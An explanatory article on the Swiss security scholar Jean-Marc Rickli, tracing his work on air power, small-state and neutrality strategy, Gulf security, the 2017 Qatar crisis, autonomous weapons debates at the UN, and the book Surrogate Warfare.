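# Jean-Marc Rickli: from strategic studies to global and emerging risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy

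## Education and early research on air power and small states

Jean-Marc Rickli is a Swiss scholar of international security and Head of Global and Emerging Risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), an institution for executive education, dialogue and policy research. His undated GCSP staff page, *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*, gives him that title, as does a GCSP paper by Vllasi and Scheidegger (2026), published in September in a series he edits. His early research covered the use of air power to coerce governments and the defence of small European countries.

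Air power and small states are both topics in strategic studies, the study of how states and armed groups use or threaten force for political ends. A scholar in this field might ask whether a bombing campaign will make a government give in, or what kind of army a country of a few million people should pay for.

The second question is hard because a small state has too little power to secure itself or change its surroundings alone. In *Neutrality After the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, Greminger and Rickli (2023) trace that weakness to a limited ability to mobilise material, relational or normative resources. (Thomas Greminger is an ambassador and the GCSP's director.) They treat power as having two sides, autonomy, which means keeping others from steering the state, and influence, which means steering others. Great powers can have both, but a small state usually has to give up some of one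 to gain the other.

A government that wants influence aligns itself with stronger states, either through an alliance with a formal promise of mutual defence or through a looser coalition like the one that fought Iraq in 1991. It gains protection but risks entrapment, which means being drawn into a partner's war in which it has no direct interest. A government that puts autonomy first stays out of such arrangements, usually by declaring itself neutral, and risks abandonment because no other state has promised to defend it. Hedging preserves some influence and some autonomy, and suits a government that cannot yet tell friend from enemy. International organisations ease the choice somewhat because their rules and procedures also constrain large members, but Greminger and Rickli consider the United Nations (UN) a weak guarantor of security while five states hold a veto in the Security Council.

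### Oxford and Geneva

Rickli took an MPhil and a doctorate in international relations at the University of Oxford. He was a Berrow scholar at Lincoln College, according to Gulf Research Centre Cambridge's *Dr. Jean-Marc Rickli*, which dates from his time teaching in Doha, and a later biography from ICoCA, a Geneva association that oversees private security companies. Up to six Swiss nationals a year receive the award under the current rules, given in Lincoln College, Oxford's *The Berrow Foundation Scholarships*. They must live in Switzerland and hold a degree from Berne, Fribourg, Geneva, Lausanne, Neuchâtel or the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. If the same rules applied in his day, his first degree came from one of those six. Geneva is the obvious guess because he held posts there.

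None of these biographies gives the title of his doctoral thesis, the year he finished it or the name of a supervisor, and the GCSP's long list of his publications does not include the thesis.

His early roles are also hard to date. According to the Gulf Research Centre Cambridge, he was president of the Geneva University Strategic Studies Group, vice-president of its Oxford counterpart and coordinator of the urban security programme at the University of Geneva, but its biography gives no years. His publications provide a rough timeline. In 2004 he compared American and European security strategies in the *Oxford Journal on Good Governance*, and the University of Geneva's European Institute published his chapter on Swedish and Swiss armed neutrality in the early Cold War. A GCSP policy brief on globalisation and war followed in February 2007. This record is consistent with him moving between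 Oxford and Geneva, though the places of publication are weak evidence of where he lived.

### Air power and coercion

Rickli's oldest pieces on the GCSP's list appeared in 2002 in the military journal *Revue Militaire Suisse*. In January he drew preliminary lessons from the war in Afghanistan, then about three months old. From March to May he published a three-part, 17-page series on air strategy in Kosovo. Its title was a question about whether the campaign had been an evolution or a revolution in the conduct of war.

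That was disputed at the time. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, accept terms on Kosovo. The alliance flew 10,484 strike sorties, and Milošević conceded without a ground invasion and without NATO losing anyone in combat. It seemed to be the first time bombing alone had beaten a state. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the bombing, credited the result to air power, and so did the historian John Keegan, who had not expected to.

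The word "alone" matters a great deal here. Coercion, the argument's central concept, means using force to convince an opponent who can still fight that holding out will be worse than giving in. Destroying the opponent's army would instead remove the choice. Because outsiders cannot easily see why a government gave in, *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate* sets out several explanations for Belgrade's capitulation and examines the part air power played in each. If Milošević also feared an invasion, or had lost hope of Russian help, then the bombing contributed to the outcome but did not win by itself. The essay also calls NATO's success mixed, which somewhat weakens the claim of a "revolution".

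Rickli's 2009 book, *The Coercive Use of Air Power in the Balkans*, widened the inquiry from one campaign to three: Deny Flight, which policed the skies over Bosnia from 1993 to 1995; Deliberate Force, the short bombing campaign against Bosnian Serb forces in 1995; and Allied Force, the Kosovo campaign. He started from the observation that theories of coercion from the air dealt with conventional wars, which were becoming rare, while Western forces were spending more of their time on crisis management. He tested the theories against the three operations and concluded that a framework for coercive air power in crisis management had emerged.

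In a conventional war, one side's commanders choose the targets. Over Bosnia, the UN had peacekeepers on the ground and a say in what NATO's aircraft did, which is the subject of Bucknam's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of UN and NATO Theater-Level Commanders* (1999). This arrangement made threats less persuasive because the people making them had to agree among themselves first.

However, three operations are a narrow base for a general framework. The same alliance carried out all of them in one region within one decade, mostly against Serb forces. Allied Force also does not fit easily in a book about peace support, since it was an open attack by an alliance on a sovereign state and so rather close to the conventional wars that the older theories addressed. In 2012 Rickli wrote about Bosnia again in the same Swiss journal, examining the war as a problem of air strategy.

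### From territorial defence to niche strategy

Operations like those in the Balkans changed what European governments wanted from their armies, which was awkward for small countries. During the Cold War, many of them had prepared to defend their own territory. Afterwards, most no longer expected an invasion, and their larger partners wanted help with missions abroad. Rickli (2008) described this shift in the subtitle of *European small states' military policies after the Cold War* as one "from territorial to niche strategies". A small state with a niche strategy specialises in a few capabilities that its partners value instead of covering every task.

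The distinction between autonomy and influence helps to explain why a government might make that choice. An army built for territorial defence gives a state autonomy because it makes the country harder to invade and doesn't depend on anyone's permission, but it is of little use to other countries. Once the threat of invasion recedes, the same spending provides less security than before. Spreading that money thinly over missions abroad would also bring very little influence, because a larger ally can do everything the small contingent does on a bigger scale. Concentrating it on one scarce skill, such as mine clearance or military transport, may give the ally a reason to listen. Later writers on small states count Rickli among the theorists who explain influence in this way.

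Greminger and Rickli still cite the 2008 article for their definition of a small state, which sets no threshold of population or spending. Some scholars would drop fixed categories altogether and speak only of the weaker party in a particular relationship, because a country can be weaker than one neighbour and stronger than another. Greminger and Rickli concede part of this when they allow that small states sometimes act offensively against smaller ones.

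Switzerland is a useful test case, partly because it moved only partway towards military cooperation. During the Cold War its policy was dissuasion, which meant that the army existed to convince any invader that it would lose more than it gained. The government also refused to enter any alliance or collective security arrangement. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the nearby threat, and in 1993 the government announced that "security through cooperation" would supplement the older reliance on neutrality and independence. Switzerland joined NATO's Partnership for Peace, a programme of cooperation with non-members, in 1996, and the UN in 2002. It also prepared its forces to operate alongside NATO's, but mainly in the air force, because sending ground troops was more politically sensitive.

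Swiss voters also limited what the army could specialise in. In 1994 they rejected a law to supply troops for UN peacekeeping, although government and parliament both backed it. Greminger and Rickli attribute the defeat to the public's traditional view of neutrality and to doubts about whether UN peacekeeping worked. Considering only threats and budgets would miss this limit, which mattered a great deal for Switzerland.

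The closest thing Switzerland has to a niche may lie outside the army, in good offices, the diplomatic term for offering hostile governments a channel of communication, a place to meet and sometimes an agenda. Greminger and Rickli think Switzerland can help reduce risks between adversaries in ways that many European states cannot. Gebhard (2013), in *Is Small Still Beautiful?*, similarly notes that people often consider small states particularly suited to mediation, though she treats Austria as a peculiar case.

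Rickli also argued publicly about Swiss defence, writing in the newspaper *Le Temps* in October 2008 that the blindness of Swiss security policy was becoming dangerous. In December he published an article on that policy's "crisis" in *Revue Militaire Suisse*. Three years later he published two more articles there, one on the decline of conscription in Europe and one on international cooperation as the foundation of security policy. He later extended the idea of a niche from armies to clean energy in the Gulf.

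A niche strategy depends above all on a peaceful neighbourhood. A country that has given up most of its heavy forces for one valued speciality relies on allies for everything else, which leaves it vulnerable when its territory is threatened. The movement Rickli described in 2008 has since at least partly reversed. European governments have turned back towards territorial defence, and Finland and Sweden gave up non-alignment to seek NATO membership after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

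### Neutrality inside and outside the European Union

A niche makes sense for a state that wants to impress its partners. Neutral states face a more delicate problem, which Rickli examined in a 2010 book chapter comparing Austrian and Swiss security policy after the Cold War. The two countries suit comparison because they are neighbours and both count as permanent neutrals under international law, but Austria joined the European Union (EU) in 1995 and Switzerland stayed out.

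Separating the law of neutrality from neutrality policy helps show what membership could change. The law is narrow. It applies in wars between states and requires a neutral to give neither side military support, apply any limits on arms exports equally to both, and keep the belligerents off its territory. A permanent neutral also has a duty in peacetime not to join a military alliance, because an attack on an ally would oblige it to fight. Everything else is policy, which each government designs for itself so that others will believe in its neutrality when war comes.

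Austria kept the legal core of its neutrality but changed the rest. By joining the EU, it also took on commitments under the Union's common foreign and security policy. Greminger and Rickli now class it as, in substance, a non-allied country, which leaves Switzerland as the only permanent neutral in Europe without such commitments. The two countries also have different histories of neutrality. Austria adopted it after the Second World War to regain its sovereignty. The European powers recognised Switzerland's in 1815, and it has since become part of how the Swiss see themselves, with 91 percent supporting it in January 2023. Comparing only these two countries cannot separate the effect of EU membership from that of history.

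After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Rickli returned to the subject in a piece for the news site SwissInfo that May and in the 2023 article with Greminger. The two argue that Switzerland stayed neutral when it adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia, because the law of neutrality does not regulate economic sanctions. They also argue that Switzerland was consistent in refusing to let Germany and others pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

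Greminger and Rickli have a good legal case, which closely follows the Swiss government's own 1993 doctrine. They also hold that neutrality policy exists to make other states believe in a country's neutrality, but Moscow declared that Switzerland had lost its neutral status and rejected the Swiss offer to mediate. They themselves see Swiss policy moving gradually towards hedging, in which the country keeps its armed neutrality but prepares in peacetime for the military cooperation it would need if it could not repel an attack alone.

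## Teaching and research in Abu Dhabi and Doha

Rickli held two teaching posts in the Gulf before moving to the GCSP. He was first an assistant professor at the Institute for International and Civil Security of Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates. He then became an assistant professor in the Defence Studies Department of King's College London and taught for King's at a military staff college in Doha, Qatar. Gulf Research Centre Cambridge gives the posts in that order and lists energy, financial and cyber security among his interests at the time. The Portobello Bookshop's contributor note describes him as a lecturer at King's, a British rank roughly equivalent to assistant professor.

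None of his biographies gives dates for either post, but he was probably in Abu Dhabi for most of 2013, judging by the GCSP's list of his writings and interviews. In May and November that year, he and Lorraine Charles published magazine articles on the UAE's energy supply and its sovereign wealth funds. In September, two Emirati newspapers, *The National* and *Khaleej Times*, interviewed him about social media in conflicts and about cyber security. He was at King's by April 2015, when he addressed a UN meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons.

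Swiss television presented Rickli as a GCSP expert on 30 December 2016. This suggests that he had left Doha by then but doesn't quite prove it, because he had already been an associate fellow of the GCSP while teaching in Doha. The timing is plausible, since the three-year contract that brought King's to Qatar would have expired in 2016 or 2017.

### The staff college in Doha

A staff college teaches mid-career officers, who already know how to lead their own units, to plan operations across the army, navy and air force. Qatar opened one in May 2013. The UAE and Oman announced defence colleges a few months later, and Bahrain followed in 2014. In *The Strategy Behind New Gulf War Colleges*, Samaan (2019), who taught at the UAE's college, attributes these moves to a desire for autonomy. Gulf governments had relied on Western allies for protection and had trained their own officers mostly in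 tactics. They now wanted officers who could connect a military operation to the government's wider aims.

Qatar nevertheless bought its course from Britain. Serco, a British company that runs public services under contract, signed a three-year, £26 million deal with Qatar's Ministry of Defence. It modelled the course on the UK's Joint Services Command and Staff College, which it had managed since 2000. According to Serco (2014), its work included adapting British course material, investing in information technology and looking after the buildings. Its teaching partners were the UK Ministry of Defence and King's. Another British company, NSC, supplied computer-assisted wargames, according to Defence IQ's *NSC and Serco provide Qatar armed forces with cutting-edge curriculum*.

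Seven members of the Defence Studies Department at King's were teaching strategy and leadership in Doha in November 2014, according to *King's academics, Qatari military, and the £26m teaching deal*, an article in the student newspaper Roar News. Their students were majors and lieutenant colonels from the Qatari army, navy, air force and Emiri Guard. Forty officers began the first year-long course, and 35 graduated on 28 June 2014 at a ceremony attended by the Emir, Qatar's ruler. In Serco's *Qatar's Emir congratulates first Defence College graduates* (2014), one of the company's directors said that each graduate could now work in a coalition headquarters anywhere in the world. This skill makes a small country more useful to its partners, so the course served Qatar's influence at least as much as the autonomy that Samaan emphasises.

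Biographies of Rickli give different names for the college. CERN's *Rickli, Jean-Marc* calls it the "Qatar National Defense College", but its correct name during his time there was the Joaan Bin Jassim Joint Command and Staff College. That name appears in a King's announcement printed by the military magazine Unipath, *Qatar military college expands offerings* (2015), and in *Joaan bin Jassim Joint Command and Staff College and Diplomatic Institute* (2019), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The variant may come from the college's National Defence Course for senior officers and officials. Gulf Times reported the course's launch in *Joaan Bin Jassim Joint Command and Staff College opens National Defence Course*. The college seems to have changed its name since. According to Al Defaiya's *Qatar’s Defence Minister Patronizes Graduation at Joaan bin Jassim Academy* (2024), a Joaan bin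 Jassim Academy for Defence Studies held a graduation in mid-2024 for its tenth joint command and staff course.

The contract was controversial in London. King's would not disclose its fee, and Roar News pointed to criticism of Qatar for funding Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed Gaza. Denise Lievesley, the dean responsible, replied that engagement was better than withdrawal and that the teaching would expose Qatari officers to liberal ideas. She added that, to her knowledge, King's staff felt free to ask uncomfortable questions about the regime. Scholars at the Brookings Institution's centre in Doha had recently said that they did not feel free to do so.

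King's and Qatar did not extend the partnership beyond the original three years. Samaan reports speculation that Qatar wanted full control of the course and that King's feared for its academic credentials. He also thinks that relying on foreign teachers undermines the purpose of such colleges. An American instructor at one of them told him that the course materials on defence planning described the US chain of command, which differed from the local one. Oman chose to do without a Western partner. Rickli also worked on the wider question of imported expertise, co-editing a 2017 book on how Gulf countries use international links to build knowledge-based economies.

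### Clean energy, alliances and Libya

In a 2014 chapter, Rickli presented clean energy as a niche through which small states could guarantee their energy security, with the Gulf countries as his example. Energy security matters even to countries that export oil and gas, because they cannot sell the fuel they burn at home for electricity and desalinated water. Solar or nuclear power can therefore protect export income, and early expertise in either may also give a small country something that others value.

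Size alone doesn't explain which governments make this choice. The Durham thesis *Greening for Self-Conservation?* compares Abu Dhabi and Qatar, two similar monarchies that responded to climate change with different methods and intensity. Its starting point is regime survival, which might well lead a ruler to invest in solar power whatever the country's size.

In a 2016 article, Rickli turned to the alliances of the small members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which consists of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that spread through the Arab world in 2011, had changed these states' position. Many people in the region thought the United States was withdrawing, and Saudi Arabia's new leadership expected the small states to do more for regional security. Rickli argued that the United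 States was still their preferred ally, but that they were adding other partners. In the terms of his earlier work, they were combining alignment with some hedging. An example is Turkey's plan for a military base in Qatar, on which Reuters interviewed him in December 2015.

Later events support Rickli's point about new partners. In 2017 several Arab states began boycotting Qatar, which led GCC members to look for security outside the organisation. Chatham House notes that the UAE formalised a partnership with Saudi Arabia that year, while Turkey sent a small contingent of troops to Qatar. American protection has proved riskier than it looked in 2016. After the recent war between Iran and the United States, Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Small States and the Security Dilemma* warns that dependence on a great power creates new vulnerabilities for small states and recommends more hedging. Rickli's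 account is consistent with this warning, since he was describing which ally these governments preferred, not how safe it would keep them.

The war in Libya was harder for small-state theory to explain. In 2011 the Qatari and Emirati air forces joined the NATO-led coalition against Muammar Gaddafi's government, and both countries also intervened on the ground. Rickli examined the UAE's political reasons for taking part, and the consequences, in a chapter for a 2016 Oxford University Press book on the war. He and Khalid Almezaini, a specialist in Middle East politics, treated the intervention as a complete break with the security traditions of the small Gulf states. Almezaini and Rickli (2016), in *The Small Gulf States*, argue that the change came about because movements such as the Muslim Brotherhood and the Islamic State threatened the Gulf monarchies at home, and because the decline of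 Egypt and Iraq left room for smaller countries to act.

Other scholars give more weight to how the two governments saw themselves. Ulrichsen, in *Small States with a Big Role*, emphasises their confidence. Qatar and the UAE looked calm and prosperous amid the uprisings, and Qatar had won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup three months earlier. Al Karbi, in a doctoral thesis covering Egypt, Libya and Yemen, goes further, arguing that the UAE no longer considered itself a small state in need of protection. If so, a theory of small states may be the wrong way to explain its behaviour. But in Libya, at least, the UAE acted within a coalition led by far stronger countries, as a small European state might have done.

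### *The Small Gulf States*

Almezaini and Rickli's book grew out of a 2014 workshop at the University of Cambridge. It came out in December 2016, although the Routledge edition has a 2017 copyright date. The editors wanted to explain how the small Gulf states behave abroad and why they behave differently from other countries in the Middle East. The contributors concentrate on Oman, Qatar and the UAE.

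Rickli and Almezaini's theoretical chapter starts from neoclassical realism. In this theory, the distribution of power among states limits what a government can do, but domestic politics and leaders' perceptions affect what it does. The chapter then carries over the choice between autonomy and influence from Rickli's European work, along with the options of alignment, defence and hedging.

The theory can account for Qatar and the UAE, although they seem at first to have escaped that choice. Neither could defend itself against a large neighbour, yet both became influential well beyond the Gulf. They gave up some autonomy to the United States in return for security, which freed them to seek influence elsewhere by spending money and attention on other people's conflicts. Almezaini and Rickli identify four tools they used: foreign aid, the media, mediation and military intervention. High oil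 and gas prices in the 2000s paid for much of this, and Qatar already had the television channel Al Jazeera.

One objection is that the smaller Gulf monarchies had little autonomy to give up. They were under British protection before they came to depend on the United States, and Qatar now hosts thousands of American troops. Relying on an outside power may be less a strategy for them than a condition they have always lived with. European neutrals such as Switzerland, for which Rickli first developed his argument, had much more freedom to choose.

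A government can send money and aircraft without influencing what others do. Qatar and the UAE helped to bring down Gaddafi, but they later backed opposing sides in Libya, and neither obtained a stable country under its preferred leaders. The UAE's involvement certainly made it more visible, but it is less clear whether it made the UAE more influential in Rickli's sense.

Kuwait is another difficulty for the theory because it is also small, rich and under American protection, but has intervened abroad far less than Qatar or the UAE. Oman has kept a low profile too, and in the book Abdullah Baabood treats its foreign policy as unlike that of the other small Gulf states. Neoclassical realism can explain these differences through leaders and their perceptions, which is how Emma Soubrier's chapter approaches Qatar and the UAE. But relying more on leaders to explain policy leaves less for a country's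 small size to explain. Rickli's theory therefore describes the options open to the Gulf states better than it predicts which one a government will choose.

In a favourable scholarly review of the book, *Book review: The small Gulf states*, Parker (2021) credits the editors with combining research on small states and on the region to assess how the Gulf states differ from European ones. He also values the evidence on how Oman, Qatar and the UAE gained influence by diplomatic, economic and other means.

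Both editors were working in Doha when they prepared the book, Rickli at the staff college and Almezaini at Qatar University. Concerns about academic freedom there make this relevant to the book's discussion of Qatar's rivalry with the UAE, though there is no sign that anyone pressured either man.

### The Qatar crisis

That rivalry became an open dispute on 5 June 2017, when Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and accused it of supporting militants. Rickli, by then in Geneva, had taught in the UAE and Qatar, and had written for *Le Temps* in March 2014 about an earlier quarrel between Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Journalists called him that day, and the GCSP's list includes six articles from 5 June, among them Reuters pieces in English and French.

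*Le Monde* published an interview with him that day, headlined (in French) "This is an existential crisis for Qatar". The next day the Swiss broadcaster RTS ran an interview under a headline calling the crisis unprecedented and without a way out. On 7 June he appeared on an Al Jazeera discussion programme about whether the GCC could still be relevant.

The alarm was too strong as a forecast, though understandable in the first week, when people in Qatar were hurrying to stock up on food and money. Qatar held out with help from Turkey, one of the additional partners Rickli had written about, and the boycott ended in January 2021. His doubts about a quick settlement were better founded, since the dispute lasted three and a half years. In January 2018 he briefed international lawyers from the Swiss defence department on the crisis and its effect on security in the Middle East.

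## Autonomous weapons at the UN and the book "Surrogate Warfare"

Rickli was still teaching in Doha when he addressed the UN in April 2015 on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. UN papers call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). With this subject, he moved from studying the security of particular countries to studying military technology. Four years later he and Andreas Krieg, a specialist in Middle Eastern security at King's, published *Surrogate Warfare*, a book on how governments pass the burden of fighting to militias, companies and machines.

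### The meeting of experts in April 2015

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in force since 1983, bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The main treaty contains general rules, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons. States can therefore add a protocol when a new weapon worries them, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995.

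Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014 and met again in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015. The second meeting was for discussion rather than negotiation. Its purpose, according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), was to understand the technology and what it might mean for international law, ethics and security.

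Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015) records that 90 countries and 30 invited speakers took part in the meeting. She coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban, so she was not a neutral observer, but her report sets out what each delegation asked. UNODA's official programme, *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, puts Rickli in the session on the afternoon of 16 April. He spoke alongside Monika Chansoria of the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in Delhi and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania. Reaching Critical Will's speaker list, *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*, gives his affiliation as King's College London.

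Delegates disagreed about whether autonomous weapons existed. Britain said that they "do not exist and may never exist", while the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that some weapons could already select targets without human intervention. Both statements could be true, because whether such weapons exist depends on the definition of autonomy.

Rickli later adopted a demanding definition of autonomy in a 2017 chapter for armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. Under it, a fully autonomous machine must travel by itself to arbitrary places, select and fire on targets, and create or change its own goals. He thought no weapon yet did all this, but some of the necessary features were spreading. He cited a study by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of 256 systems with some autonomous features. Homing and navigation were the oldest and most widespread features.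 Loitering, in which an aircraft waits over an area until a suitable target appears, was among the newest. When a loitering weapon can also tell targets apart, its operator no longer has to choose a specific target before launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which searches an area and attacks what it finds, comes close to the UN's definition of an autonomous weapon but not to Rickli's.

### Strategic stability

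Rickli's talk covered strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. His 2017 chapter explains the idea through the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, and neither could block the other's retaliation, so neither could gain by starting a war.

Rickli argued that autonomous weapons would upset this balance because they favour the attacker. When attacking is easier than defending, both governments expect to lose more by waiting than by striking first. In a crisis, even a government that wants peace has a reason to destroy its rival's weapons before they can be launched. Rickli expected governments to adopt such strategies of pre-emption and concluded that autonomous weapons would probably be very destabilising.

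Swarming may be one source of the attacker's advantage. START InSight's *Swarming and Machine Teaming*, which reports on a 2018 armasuisse workshop, defines it as the use of cheap autonomous machines, generally small drones or robots, that coordinate with one another on a task. China's delegate asked Rickli to say more about it and said he understood it to mean using such weapons en masse "like insects in a swarm to attack a country or a city". Any large salvo can exhaust a defender's interceptors, but the machines in a swarm also coordinate, so if some are shot down, the rest can redistribute the work.

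Greece asked Rickli whether it would be hard to trace an attack to its perpetrator. The answer affects stability because deterrence by retaliation requires knowing whom to punish. The threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, and a government that guesses wrongly may start a war with a state that had no part in the attack.

Austria asked Rickli about offensive and defensive use. Wareham records all three questions but none of his replies. Austria's question was perhaps the most awkward for him, because his argument about pre-emption depends on autonomy helping attackers more than defenders. According to *Swords and Shields*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, it is unclear which side will benefit. Cheap drones might overwhelm air defences and clear the way for crewed aircraft, but artificial intelligence (AI) can also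 improve those defences. Which side gains more will depend on which uses matter most, how much they cost and how well the machines work despite enemy interference.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to this more cautious view. Small drones, most of them steered by people, have made advancing across open ground very dangerous for both armies. This favors the defender, though the advantage may not last.

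Other scholars have shared Rickli's conclusion about stability. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, predicted that the weapons would spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for a ban at the 2015 meeting and warned delegates about software errors, unexpected interactions between complex systems and attacks too fast for people to stop.

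Speed is dangerous whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Two purely defensive systems could react to each other's movements and start shooting before an officer on either side understood what was happening. Rickli could therefore be right that autonomous weapons make war more likely, even if he is wrong that they favor the offensive.

### Armed groups

The other main topic of Rickli's talk was non-state actors, meaning terrorists, insurgents and other armed groups. According to *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (Chertoff, 2018), he warned that autonomous weapons would be valuable to these groups, which might use them for terrorism and indiscriminate violence. The summary is sympathetic, since Philip Chertoff wrote it during a fellowship at the GCSP and thanked Rickli for his comments.

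Chertoff added that such groups might use the weapons sooner than armies would, because a professional army needs weapons predictable enough for its commanders to control them and obey the laws of war. A terrorist group may not mind if a machine kills the wrong people, and may even want it to. Several delegations raised similar concerns in 2015. Iraq's delegation said that Islamic State forces had bought armed drones on the black market, and asked how governments could keep autonomous weapons from terrorists. Jordan supported Iraq, and Sierra Leone also raised the danger.

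However, Chertoff doubted that armed groups could soon build such weapons themselves. They could find blueprints and machine-learning code online, but they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from working with a technology. He pointed out that a Mexican cartel had hung a bomb from a drone by a string and set it off with a separate radio detonator. The Islamic State's chemical weapons followed almost two decades of work by Sunni militants in Iraq. He therefore thought armed groups were more likely to buy or otherwise obtain finished weapons, and he proposed controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of goods that need an export licence.

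That judgement was reasonable in 2018 but is probably much less sound now. Many people have since learned from the war in Ukraine how to build and arm cheap drones, and export licences for military systems do little to stop someone who starts with a commercial drone.

Rickli continued to speak at the UN, in later years for the GCSP. The GCSP's list of his statements includes one to a meeting held by the UN's disarmament research institute in November 2015 and one on AI and the defence industry to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts in November 2017. He also addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, on AI and strategic stability in August 2017, and returned in June 2018 with a statement titled "Artificial Intelligence and New Weapons of Mass Destruction".

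The talks moved slowly. Swissinfo interviewed him in March 2019 and wrote in its French headline that the great powers were blocking the debate. The Group of Governmental Experts was due to report to the convention's review conference in 2026, and it had produced no binding rules when that year began.

### What surrogate warfare means

A government that wants to avoid blame for an attack can send an autonomous drone or arm a militia. Krieg and Rickli called both options "surrogate warfare" in a January 2018 article in *Defence Studies* and again in their book *Surrogate Warfare*, which Georgetown University Press published in May 2019. In surrogate warfare, a patron hands some or all of the burden of war to human or technological substitutes. The patron is usually a state but can also be an armed group.

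An essay on the GCSP website lists other states, commercial military companies, mercenaries, criminal organisations, terrorists and insurgents as human substitutes, and bots, drones and robots as technological ones. It groups internet trolls, who are people, with the bots. GCSP's *The transformation of warfare in the 21st century* (2019), a notice for a public discussion with Krieg and Rickli, gives arming rebels, flying armed drones and spreading propaganda online as examples of surrogate warfare.

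A patron may delegate because a surrogate is cheaper than an army, or has skills and local knowledge that the army lacks. Delegating also puts some distance between the patron and acts that would be politically or legally embarrassing. Krieg and Rickli emphasise changes in the wars that governments fight. These wars are often far from home, against groups that are part insurgency and part criminal business, and regular troops have fought them at great cost with poor results. Voters see little reason to send soldiers, but they still expect protection from terrorism. Surrogates let a government act against the threat while keeping most of the risk at a distance.

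Krieg and Rickli call this "neotrinitarian" war. The name refers to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist whose account of war they read as a triangle of state, soldier and people. In that model, the state decides to fight, its soldiers fight and the people bear the losses. If a foreign militia or a machine does the fighting, many of the losses fall outside the triangle, and the public has less reason to ask whether the war is worth it.

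Rulers hired mercenaries long before they had national armies, and the 2018 article describes surrogate warfare as partly a return to pre-modern practice. But it argues that the relationship between the state and those who fight for it has changed, because the state's own soldier no longer carries most of the burden. The article also covers air power, Rickli's first subject, by discussing states that combine aircraft, drones and cyber-weapons with local fighters on the ground.

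### Burden and control

A state that delegates a war loses some control over it, because a militia has its own enemies and ambitions and will pursue them with the state's weapons. In an endorsement on the publisher's page for Krieg and Rickli's *Surrogate Warfare*, the political scientist Lawrence Freedman asks whether states can shift risks to others without letting other agendas take priority over their own interests.

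How much control a patron loses depends on the arrangement. Williams (2020), reviewing *Surrogate Warfare* for *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes the range of arrangements the book covers. A patron can place special forces among the fighters to train and advise them, which gives it some influence over daily operations but puts its own troops at risk. It can supply equipment and training from a distance, or just send money. At the far end, it only benefits from the actions of a group that was going to fight anyway, so it carries no burden and has no control.

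Iran is the book's main example. It works through the Islamic Revolutionary Guards Corps, especially the Quds Force, which have created, trained and equipped armed groups abroad. These groups are central to Iran's overall strategy and, as Williams reports, do more than help with single missions. The strategy moves Iran's front lines outside the country and keeps possible enemies busy elsewhere. Krieg and Rickli treat Iran as the most extensive and effective innovator in surrogate warfare.

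Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement, shows how the arrangement works. Iran gains a force near Israel's border without stationing an army there, and Lebanese fighters take most of the casualties. Technology can also make a human surrogate more useful. Chertoff notes that Hezbollah has used Iranian-made military drones since 2004. But Hezbollah is also a political party with voters to consider, so Iran cannot assume that it will fight whenever needed.

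Later events have weakened the book's favorable assessment of Iran's effectiveness. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders in 2024 and bombed Iran directly in June 2025, and Iran has since fought a war with the United States. Iran's surrogates may have delayed an attack on its territory, but they didn't prevent one. The case still supports the book's general point that a patron depends on the fate of surrogates it only partly controls.

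With machines, control is lost in a different way. Krieg and Rickli treat drone operations as a first step towards much more autonomous systems, and they see cyber operations as part of the same development. As these systems become faster, people may have too little time to make a meaningful decision about an attack. Governments will also find the technology harder to regulate because commercial companies do much of the innovation. Google's staff provided one check when their objections largely led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military AI project. Williams points out that the book mentions this episode but does not consider whether the culture of technology firms could serve as a form of regulation.

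### Is it more than proxy war?

Reviewers liked the book, with reservations. Wingo (2020), in *Surrogate Warfare*, a review from the US National Defense University, calls it ambitious and useful, and describes it as updating the concept of proxy warfare to consider machines as well. Williams goes further, finding the case for a transformation of war compelling. He thinks the combination of new human and technological surrogates strains older ways of thinking.

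He considers the chapter on ethics probably the weakest in the book. He finds its history of just war theory, the tradition of asking when and how people may fight, too crude to persuade. The chapter then goes through the traditional tests, such as just cause and last resort, almost as a checklist. His main complaint is that Krieg and Rickli apply old moral concepts to a form of war they call revolutionary without asking whether the concepts should change as well.

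Grouping militias, contractors and drones under a single concept is most useful for explaining why governments delegate. A minister who wants to act abroad without losing soldiers can choose any of the three, and a theory limited to proxies would consider only some of them. Governments also combine them. In 2017, American aircraft supported local forces against the Islamic State in Raqqa, the subject of a piece by Rickli published by BBC News. The term "proxy war" adequately describes the role of the local forces there but leaves out the aircraft.

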